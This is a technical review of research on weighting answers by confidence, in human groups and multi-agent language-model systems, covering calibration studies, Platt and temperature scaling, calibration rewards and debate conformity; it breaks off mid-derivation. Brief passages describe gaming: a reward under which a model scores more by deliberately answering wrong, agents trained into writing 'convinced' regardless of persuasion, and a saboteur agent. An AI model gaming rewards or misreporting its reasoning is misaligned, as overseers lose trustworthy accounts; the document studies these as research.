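In the model that fitted the data best, a student's confidence in their ranking of an item did not significantly predict the ranking's error. The formula that converted confidence into weights also made those weights very unequal. Three members who rated their confidence at 1, 3 and 5 would receive 2%, 12% and 87% of the weight. A small group could therefore rely almost entirely on one person, who would not reliably be the one who knew most, and lose most of the benefit of combining several opinions.

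Most of the groups seem to have given their members roughly equal weight. In 64% of them, the error of the agreed ranking was closest to that of the equally weighted combination, as equality bias would predict. When Hamada and colleagues simulated groups of up to 50 people, moderate confidence weights did improve accuracy, and more so in larger groups. In a larger group, several people are likely to share the highest confidence ratings, so one person's misplaced confidence does less harm.

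## What a language model's stated confidence is worth as a weight

Weighting by confidence did not help the students who ranked items for survival on the moon, because their confidence barely tracked their accuracy. The same can happen when a program collects answers and confidence scores from several language models and gives more weight to the more confident answers. Whether this helps depends on how well calibrated the scores are, how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and whether they are comparable across models.

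### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

That nine-point gap combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right, and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were fabricated. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

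These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test that varies only difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability for any guess. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for a one-year margin, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, when the real figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by 46 points between the two margins when it should have risen by 82. People show the same pattern.

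Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did much better on the lifespan test than the six ordinary chat models:

| Lifespan test | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with the real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
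| Reports that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The difference also appears between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a calibration error of 0.031, and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 had 0.124. Still, the correlation of 0.94 is probably higher than it would be on most other questions. A model trained on the life tables can come close to calculating the right number here, which it usually can't do elsewhere.

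### How the leading models of 2026 compare

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, which each model answered three times. A quarter of the questions asked about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

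The last column below shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The difference between the last two columns shows how much each model gained or lost by varying its stated confidence from question to question.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
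|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score, but Gemini's score comes more from its higher accuracy. Opus's confidence improves its score by 0.079, about twice as much as Gemini's does, so it would probably make the better weight. The volunteer's confidence was more useful than either model's. Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 55% every time than it did with the confidence it reported.

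The mix of questions makes discrimination look easier than it usually is. A model scores well for being sure about arithmetic and unsure about the kiosk, but that difference in confidence wouldn't help a group choose between two answers to the same hard problem.

Mathematical proofs are harder to judge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and more for the other models. These three models differed more at the top of the confidence scale, where the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus and 0.12 for Gemini. High-confidence reports matter most in a log-odds vote because they get the largest weights.

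Anthropic has published a cruder signal for its Mythos 5.1 model, the rate at which it declines to answer factual questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Declining amounts to a weight of zero in a vote, so the newer model would cast more votes, both right and wrong.

Stated confidence may be worth even less on long tasks. Lin and colleagues followed agents built on four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Some of the overconfidence appeared only late in a task, and averaging over all steps hid it.

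### When two models both say 98%

Two models can be equally confident on average but differ widely in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed leading models on charts and tables shown as images. For three of these models, the table below compares the log-odds weight based on average confidence with the weight based on actual accuracy.

| | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Weight from confidence | Weight from accuracy |
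|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | 3.84 | 3.51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | 3.79 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | 2.12 | 3.51 |

A vote weighted by these averages would give Gemini nearly twice as much weight as Fable, when Gemini should get about half as much. The quiz had only 34 questions, each in three versions, so Gemini's 16 errors may come from a handful of misread charts. But Michael and colleagues found an even wider gap in confidence on the lifespan test. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same chance of being right, 53% and 54%, but their stated confidence averaged 80% and 50%.

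GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but it was overconfident on another task. Sánchez also gave the models folders of invented financial documents and 41 questions that required combining facts from several files. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. It gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, which left little room to distinguish the doubtful ones.

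Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. It was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of the 20 answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence. That difference would be useful for weighting its votes, although 20 answers is a small sample.

The financial results probably overstate the models' overconfidence, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over formatting, such as how a date was written. In a harder version of the task, with irrelevant documents added, the six models had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of the answers graded wrong. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50%.

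### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers might seem a more direct measure of its confidence than the number it writes. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 downloadable models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then calculated the probability the model had given its chosen option relative to the others.

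Across individual questions, the average correlation between the probabilities models assigned and the confidence they stated was only 0.135. It was 0.48 when both measures were first averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt. Models that generally assign high probabilities therefore also tend to state high confidence, but on a particular question one measure is a poor guide to the other.

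This is partly because both measures often cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare. Such clustering was especially common after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models also had a higher calibration error in their stated confidence, 0.287 compared with 0.191 for models without that training. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Adding remarks that conveyed an attitude towards the model could raise its stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities.

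A low correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer doesn't show which predicts accuracy better. Michael and colleagues compared the two in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration errors, with the error for stated confidence often slightly lower. But the comparison was biased against the probabilities because the models had reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, it will give C a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

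Neither comparison includes any of today's strongest models. Companies often withhold the token probabilities of those models, which makes it hard for outsiders to run the same test on them.

### Correcting each model separately

ReConcile, a system that Chen, Saha and Bansal introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to use stated confidence in a group of different models. It asks each model for its confidence and then rescales the answer. According to *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), the rescaling is fixed and overlooks differences in reliability between models. A fixed rule can stop a routine 95% from counting as near-certainty, but it can't fix the problem in the chart quiz, because it rescales GPT-5.6-sol's 98% and Gemini's 98% identically.

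Lin and Hooi fitted a separate correction for each model, using questions with known answers. One method, Platt scaling, turns a raw score s into

1/(1 + e^(−(As + B)))

with A and B chosen to fit that model's record. Another, temperature scaling, makes the model's token probabilities more or less extreme by a factor that also comes from its record.

Lin and Hooi tested these corrections on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, using questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The raw scores came from the token probabilities of each answer, not from numbers the models stated. For cases where one model was right and the other wrong before any discussion, they counted how often the right one had the higher score, leaving out ties.

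| Correction | Right model was surer | Cases without a tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 212 |
| Platt scaling | 66.8% | 394 |
| Temperature scaling | 68.3% | 338 |

As long as A is positive, Platt scaling keeps each model's answers in the same order. It changes only how one model's scores line up with the other's, so the improvement in that row seems to come from making the two models' scores more comparable. The correction also separated the models in many more cases, so the rows cover different cases and the six-point gain is only approximate.

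Even after correction, the surer model was wrong in about a third of these disagreements. Siding with it is still useful when neither model is clearly better. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3% and Phi-4 scored 78.2%, so always siding with Phi-4 would probably have been right in only somewhat more than half of the disagreements.

Some corrections work badly. Histogram binning aims directly at calibration by sorting a model's past answers into bins by score and replacing each new score with the share of correct answers in its bin. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it gave the correct model the higher score in only 55.2% of disagreements, compared with 61.4% for Platt scaling and 65.8% for temperature scaling. Lin and Hooi suggest that histogram binning lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores too much, even on questions the model answered correctly.

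### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of correcting the numbers afterwards, developers can train a model to state better ones. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for correct answers, so overconfidence costs it nothing. A method called RLCR adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = correct − λ × (correct − p)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the stated confidence, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

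Suppose λ is 1 and the model has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for three possible reports.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.450 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.490 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.4275 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is q, stating p instead lowers the average reward by (p − q)², whether p is too high or too low. Scoring rules that reward honesty in this way are called proper. Squaring is essential here. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.28 for stating 70% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty.

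If the penalty is too large, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrong. With λ at 1, an honest model scores q² on average, which is never negative. With λ at 2, a model that has a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 for an honest report, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence.

In practice, this reward doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence on unfamiliar questions. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used it to train a small model on mostly mathematical problems. On graduate-level science questions, the model was right 37.6% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.562, all from overconfidence.

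Wang and colleagues proposed a different reward, RLCM, which depends more on the order of the confidence scores than on their level. They attached a small network, or probe, that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. They stopped the model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer four times at each. The reward grows as the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the answers were right rises above its average at the other points. On the science questions, the model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.102.

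### A low calibration error can still make a poor weight

Wang and colleagues then used confidence to choose among repeated answers from a single model. They compared a majority vote with a vote that adds up the raw confidence behind each answer. All three versions in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which is much smaller than a leading model.

| Training reward | One answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Change from weighting |
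|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | +0.4 points |
| Brier penalty on stated confidence (RLCR) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | −0.8 points |
| Confidence gap, read by a probe (RLCM) | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | +1.5 points |

The researchers trace the loss in the second row to the model's narrow choice of numbers. Most of its reports were close to zero, with a smaller cluster around 50%. Such numbers can do harm even if they are unrelated to accuracy. If two answers come with 50% confidence and ten others with 1%, the two will win whenever they agree, by 1.0 to at most 0.1, and the other ten votes cannot change the result.

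This explanation does not account for why the reports averaged 23%, well below the model's accuracy, when all of the same model's calibration error in the paper's main comparison came from overconfidence. The two measurements may cover different sets of answers.

Wang and colleagues also argue more generally that a model can have low calibration error and still be poor at ranking answers to the same question. Calibration error is averaged over a whole test, while a weighted vote depends on which answer to a question gets the higher confidence. Their experiment doesn't establish this by itself, because the version that lost accuracy from weighting was also the worst calibrated, with an overall calibration error of 0.189, compared with 0.091 for the version that gained most. The two versions also got their confidence from different sources, one from written numbers and the other from a probe.

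A model's stated confidence can distinguish between questions without distinguishing between its answers to the same question. Consider a hypothetical model that answers 100 easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, and 100 hard ones, where it is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Its calibration error is zero, and its AUROC is a respectable 0.70. Suppose a program asks it one of the hard questions five times and gets two answers of X, which is correct, and three of Y. All five come with 60% confidence, so Y wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.2, just as it would win a majority vote. Weighting this model's answers by confidence never changes the result of a majority vote, because all its answers to a given question have the same weight.

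A second model also answers X twice and Y three times, but states 90% confidence each time it answers X and 50% each time it answers Y. X wins on total confidence, 1.8 to 1.5. Halving every stated confidence would change this model's calibration but not the winner.

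## What happens when AI agents discuss: confident errors, conformity and compromise

In a discussion, agents decide for themselves how much weight to give each other's confidence, whereas a program that counts votes applies a fixed rule. A wrong answer can then win in at least three ways. The group can follow its most confident member, follow the majority, or compromise between a member who knows the answer and members who don't.

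Suppose five agents estimate how many rooms a hotel has. One has seen the hotel's records and correctly says 400. Three guess 100, without much confidence. The fifth says 700 and is 95% sure. The group will answer 700 if it follows the most confident agent, 100 if it follows the majority, and 280 if it averages the five estimates.

Real discussions rarely separate the effects of majority size, confidence and compromise. Agents can't average their answers to a multiple-choice question, so they can only follow the majority or the most confident agent, and both often lead to the same answer. Koriat found that people are surer of popular answers, and the same may be true of language models. If a wrong answer wins when it is both popular and confidently held, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the number of supporters or their confidence persuaded the others.

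### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

A group that ignores confidence is a useful baseline. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models such a group mathematically, treating agents' answers like draws from an urn. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it has a 60% chance of being right. All five agents then see all five answers, and each adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer, including its own.

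| Right answers among the five | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances in the middle one, is exactly 60%, the same as before the discussion. On average, a new ball doesn't change the mix, because it has a 60% chance of being a right one. Some discussions move towards the truth and others move away from it by the same amount overall. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads.

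A vote can even be less accurate after the discussion than before it. In this example, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the agents talk and 66.7% after one round. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have now added the same balls to their urns, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

Agents in the model count answers without judging the arguments for them, so a lone agent with a proof has no more influence than one with a guess. Trouche and colleagues saw single members with the right answer persuade whole groups on logic puzzles, which could happen in the model only by luck. The theorem therefore describes what happens when agents treat each other's answers as votes. Experiments can test whether real agents do this.

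Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven sets of questions, with five copies of the same model in each discussion. The table gives average accuracy. In the sparse version, each agent read only some of the others' answers. In the central version, one agent combined everyone's answers each round.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
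| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, sparse | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The plain vote had the highest average accuracy for both models, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. The agents' average individual accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But for Qwen, the vote's entire advantage over two rounds of full discussion came from 100 arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote stayed more than two percentage points ahead even without the arithmetic problems.

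### When surer answers count for more

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made one change to the urn model. They weighted each answer by its stated confidence, so an answer with 90% confidence adds nine tenths of a ball. They proved that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, as long as right answers are stated with more confidence on average than wrong ones.

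In the five-agent example, suppose the agents are 90% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong. After one round, the expected belief in the right answer is 63.7% instead of 60%.

This condition has to hold on each question, not just on average over many. In the appendix, Zhu and colleagues define it relative to the agents' current beliefs, which belong to one question, and require it for every agent in every round. It can easily fail on a consensually wrong question. Suppose each urn starts with two balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and agents are 90% confident when they give the wrong answer but 60% confident when they give the right one. The expected belief in the right answer then falls from 40% to 36.3%. If the agents had ignored confidence, it would have stayed at 40%.

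If nine questions in ten were like the first example and one in ten like the second, belief in the right answer would rise by about three points on average. Someone who checked only the average would think weighting by confidence was working, even though it made the group do worse on the misleading questions. This can happen even when the agents are perfectly calibrated.

The proof also has a gap, because one step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, and the two are not equal in general. Suppose each of the five urns starts with the weight of a single ball, 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. Wrong answers always come with 50% confidence. Right answers come with 10% confidence half of the time and 95% the other half, so their average confidence is slightly higher, at 52.5%. The theorem's condition holds, but the expected belief in the right answer falls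 slightly. Adding the second half of a ball shifts an urn's mix less than adding the first half, so the very confident right answers don't make up for the hesitant ones. The gap doesn't affect the result when right answers consistently come with more confidence than wrong ones, as in the first example.

### What training agents to use confidence achieved

Zhu and colleagues doubted that ordinary language models would make good use of each other's confidence. They therefore trained two small models to state better-calibrated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and to answer correctly after reading other agents' answers and confidence. Five copies of each trained model then discussed six sets of questions. The table compares their results with those of a majority vote among untrained copies.

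| | Qwen: vote | Qwen: trained discussion | Llama: vote | Llama: trained discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.8% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 76.2% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
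| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 88.2% |

The trained discussions did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. Half of the differences were 1.2 points or less, and the scores come without margins of error, so some of the differences may be noise. The largest gains are more encouraging because they were on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which the researchers had kept out of training.

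Not all of the gain comes from confidence, since the voting models had no extra training. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to pick the best answer from a discussion without rewarding it for calibrated confidence. When both versions started from the same kind of varied answers, the one with the confidence reward scored 1.4 points higher on average.

Five copies of Qwen usually agreed from the start, giving only 1.45 different answers per question on average. Zhu and colleagues therefore drew ten answers and began the discussion with the five that differed most. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But adding this step to the trained discussions raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. The agents mostly failed to choose the newly available right answers, or lost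 as many answers elsewhere as they gained.

At one stage of training, the agents learned to skip the others' reasoning and just give a final answer. The researchers stopped this by rewarding phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". An agent trained this way may write that a peer has convinced it even if the peer's argument made no difference, so its transcript is weak evidence about who persuaded whom.

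### Wrong groups grow more confident too

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how discussions between agents go wrong. They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, usually with three, five or seven agents built on open models. In most tasks, the agents answered alone and then saw each other's answers, confidence and explanations for up to five rounds. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round.

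The agents' stated confidence rose in discussions that ended with the right answer, and about twice as much in those that ended with a wrong one. Subtracting the rise from the final confidence, both given in the paper, gives the approximate starting confidence.

| Average stated confidence | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First round | about 87.6% | about 78.9% |
| Final round | 93.1% | 89.3% |
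| Rise | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |

The larger rise may partly reflect a ceiling, since an agent that starts at 79% has more room to rise than one that starts at 88%. The more important change is that the gap in confidence between discussions that ended right and those that ended wrong shrank from almost nine points before the agents talked to less than four afterwards. Discussion made confidence a weaker signal of which groups to trust by the time someone outside the group would read it.

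Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.6 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 7.4 points in those that ended with the wrong one. Pitre and colleagues conclude that confidence alone should not determine which agent to trust or when to end the discussion.

How quickly a group agreed was a better guide to whether it was right. Groups were right about 82% of the time when all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, and about 46% of the time when they needed more rounds. Agents disagree more on hard questions, so this gap doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors.

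In the paper, "premature consensus", in which agents agree too early or follow the others without checking the answer, appeared in 71% of failed discussions but only 20% of successful ones. However, the language model that labelled the discussions had different instructions for each group. It had to summarise what had gone wrong in the failed discussions, whereas it listed any errors it could find in the successful ones without being told the outcome. A model that has been told a group failed is more likely to describe the group's agreement as premature.

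The same paper also makes a fairer comparison, using 152 pairs of discussions. Both discussions in a pair were about the same question, but one reached the right answer and the other a wrong one. A model that didn't know the outcomes found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 discussions, split almost evenly between the right and wrong ones. Premature consensus seems to be common whether or not a group is right, so the 71% figure is poor evidence that it causes failure.

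### Following the majority

The first-round answers give better evidence about conformity. For six of the subjects, Pitre and colleagues recorded whether the initial majority and the final answer were each right.

| First-round majority | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

Groups kept a correct majority answer about 91% of the time and a wrong one about 66% of the time. A minority that started with the right answer lost more than twice as often as it prevailed. Correct minorities did worse in larger groups. They prevailed in 7.9% of discussions and lost in 11.4% when there were three agents, compared with 2.5% and 17.7% when there were seven. Part of this may be because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one agent with the right answer.

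A majority vote would have served those minorities no better, because a minority never wins a vote. After discussion, these groups were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.7% for their first-round majorities. Not all of this gain can be attributed to agents persuading each other, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Choi and colleagues, who found discussion no better than a vote. Almost half of the discussions included at least one response in which an agent gave no usable answer, so some first-round majorities may have been wrong only because agents had not yet committed to an answer. Some groups also had a supervisor that asked questions and could make the final decision.

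On ethics questions, by contrast, accuracy fell from 70.5% for the first-round majority to 61.5% for the final answer. Correct minorities lost in 28.8% of these discussions and prevailed in 1.9%. Pitre and colleagues note that groups recovered from wrong majorities more often on medical questions, where the discussions drew more on evidence. This fits research on human groups, in which the right answer wins when someone can demonstrate it, but the tasks differed in too many ways for the comparison to test that explanation.

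Agents sometimes drop correct answers as well as failing to spread them. Pitre and colleagues cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), which found that discussion can lower accuracy because agents abandon correct answers after reading their peers' responses.

But conformity can help when the majority is usually right. On Choi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, nearly every group of Qwen agents started with a correct majority, and many then lost it during the discussion. In one variant, each agent adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 76% to 92%, and the average over all seven sets rose by about three points to 76.3%, still just below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

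Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Group Perspective Matters* that filtering answers by confidence can strengthen conformity, although it might seem to protect minorities because a lone expert should be confident. Some systems pass an answer on to other agents only if its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose three agents say Sydney is the capital of Australia, each with at least 80% confidence, and two say Canberra, with 60% and 65%. A 70% threshold would remove both correct answers, and the agents would then see unanimous support for the wrong one.

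Wu and colleagues measure how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, rather than relying on stated confidence. A separate program then learns from these similarities which peers each agent should read. The paper reports higher accuracy with less text. However, similarity can also mislead, because agents that share a misconception will resemble each other too.

### Averaging the expert away

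In the third kind of failure, the group knows who the expert is but still doesn't adopt the expert's answer. Pappu and colleagues saw this most clearly in ranking tasks, including the moon-landing exercise that Hamada and colleagues gave to students. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent in a group of four the official reasoning about how useful each item was. They scored the rankings with the same error measure, so lower scores are better.

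The expert working alone had an average error of about 15. Its group had an error of 25.1 when nobody identified the expert and 25.4 when the researchers told everyone who it was. They explicitly instructed the agents to start from the expert's complete ranking and not to compromise or average. When all four agents had the official information, the group's error was 16.2, so discussion did little damage by itself, and the larger error came from mixing one informed agent with three uninformed ones.

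In one transcript, for example, some agents wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list because the moon is cold. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues had a language model label this kind of behaviour in 30 conversations per task. On the moon task, groups that compromised more fell further behind their expert, with a correlation of 0.55. Groups that deferred more to the expert did better. The pattern was similar in a task about choosing a student president, but not statistically significant in a third, about surviving a yacht fire. These are correlations, so some groups may have compromised more because their expert argued badly. A stronger sign that compromise was the problem came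 from an automated search for better instructions, which ended up producing an instruction to copy the expert exactly. In that test, the group's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own 13.6.

The paper contrasts this with human teams, which it says reliably match an expert once they know who the expert is. The evidence on humans is more mixed, because people can show equality bias even when they know who is better, much as these agents did.

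Compromise is a weaker explanation for questions with a single short answer. On five benchmarks of such questions, Pappu and colleagues used the answer key to tell each team which member was best to follow on each problem.

| | Best single member | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
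| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

With this help, the teams beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks. They still got some questions wrong that they would have got right by always copying the named agent. The paper's summary attributes its headline shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% to teams that knew who the expert was, but the figures come from teams that did not. The same calculation gives 3.7% to 24.2% for the teams in this table. Real teams would not have this help, because providing it requires knowing the answers.

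Compromise may also help protect groups from sabotage. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group. The groups' rankings got only slightly worse. The researchers suggest that compromise reduces a saboteur's influence in the same way that it reduces an expert's.

That is plausible, but averaging alone would give a group limited protection. If a group of four averaged its rankings equally, the saboteur would still have a quarter of the influence. The group would do better if the three honest agents followed each other and ignored the saboteur, so the protection may come more from conformity than from compromise. The researchers also ran each condition only three times. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, by contrast, a single misinformed agent lowered the scores on ethics questions, possibly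 because an honest agent's believable mistake is harder to dismiss than a saboteur's absurd ranking.

### Is it confidence or numbers?

There is much stronger evidence that wrong majorities tend to survive discussion than that one confident agent can overturn a group. Pitre and colleagues report confidence averaged over whole discussions, and these averages don't show whose answer won. Agents may also grow confident because they agree, rather than agree because one of them was confident.

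Their records include every agent's answer and confidence in every round, so they could be used for a better test. The test would count how often the group ended up with the most confident agent's answer when that agent began in the minority. In Koriat's similar count for pairs of people, the more confident partner won more than half of the disagreements.

Even that count would not separate confidence from the quality of the argument, since surer agents may also give better reasons. A cleaner experiment would show an agent a peer's answer twice, with the same reasons but with 55% confidence one time and 95% the other, and compare how often the agent switches to that answer. None of the comparisons that Zhu, Pitre or Pappu and their colleagues report isolates confidence. In the misinformation study, the misinformed agent was no more persuasive than other dissenters, but that study varied what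 an agent knew rather than how sure it sounded.

A confident wrong agent may therefore have less power in a discussion than in a confidence-weighted vote. The vote always gives an answer stated with 95% confidence more weight than one stated with 55%, while an agent in a discussion may ignore both numbers and consider the reasons, or how many agents support each answer. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to use confidence because they suspected untrained agents might ignore it.

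In an example from their paper, five agents were asked which phase the moon is in if it sets at noon. Two said waning crescent and two said full, with confidence of 2 or 3 out of 10. The fifth said third quarter, which is correct, with confidence of 2. One of the agents that had said full then switched to third quarter, which was neither the most popular answer nor the one given with the most confidence. This agent called the fifth agent's reasoning "particularly strong", but its own explanation was muddled and still allowed that the moon might be full. Its confidence nevertheless rose from 3 to 8. Any agent that read its answer in the next round would have seen far more confidence than its argument justified.

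## Calibration given the case and given what others have said

When the agent in the moon example switched answers, its confidence rose from 3 to 8 out of 10. Suppose the agent is calibrated, so the answers it gives with confidence 8 are right 80% of the time overall. Those answers could still be right only half the time when it has just adopted them from another agent, if they are right more than 80% of the time otherwise. Ordinary calibration averages over every question an agent answers and everything the other agents might have said. The members of a group can therefore all be calibrated and still mislead each other.

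### Two calibrated observers who do worse together

Suppose two observers must say whether a number d is positive or negative. It comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Each observer sees d plus noise, whose standard deviation σ is 1 for the first observer and 3 for the second. Both know τ and their own σ, so each can report the true probability that d is positive given what it saw. Both observers are therefore perfectly calibrated, and their confidence is comparable. The pair follows whichever observer is more confident.

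An observer that sees x should estimate d as xτ²/(σ² + τ²), with an uncertainty of στ/√(σ² + τ²). Dividing the estimate by the uncertainty gives

z = xτ / (σ√(σ² + τ²))

The probability that d is positive depends only on z. It is 50% when z is 0 and 84% when z is 1. As with the pairs who judged a faint target, following the surer observer amounts to adding the two z's and taking the sign of the total. Write a for the factor that multiplies x, which is τ/(σ√(σ² + τ²)). For a given d, the total averages d(a₁ + a₂) and has a standard deviation of √(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²), so the pair's sensitivity is

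(a₁ + a₂) / √(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²)

The better observer alone has a sensitivity of 1/σ₁, which is 1.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
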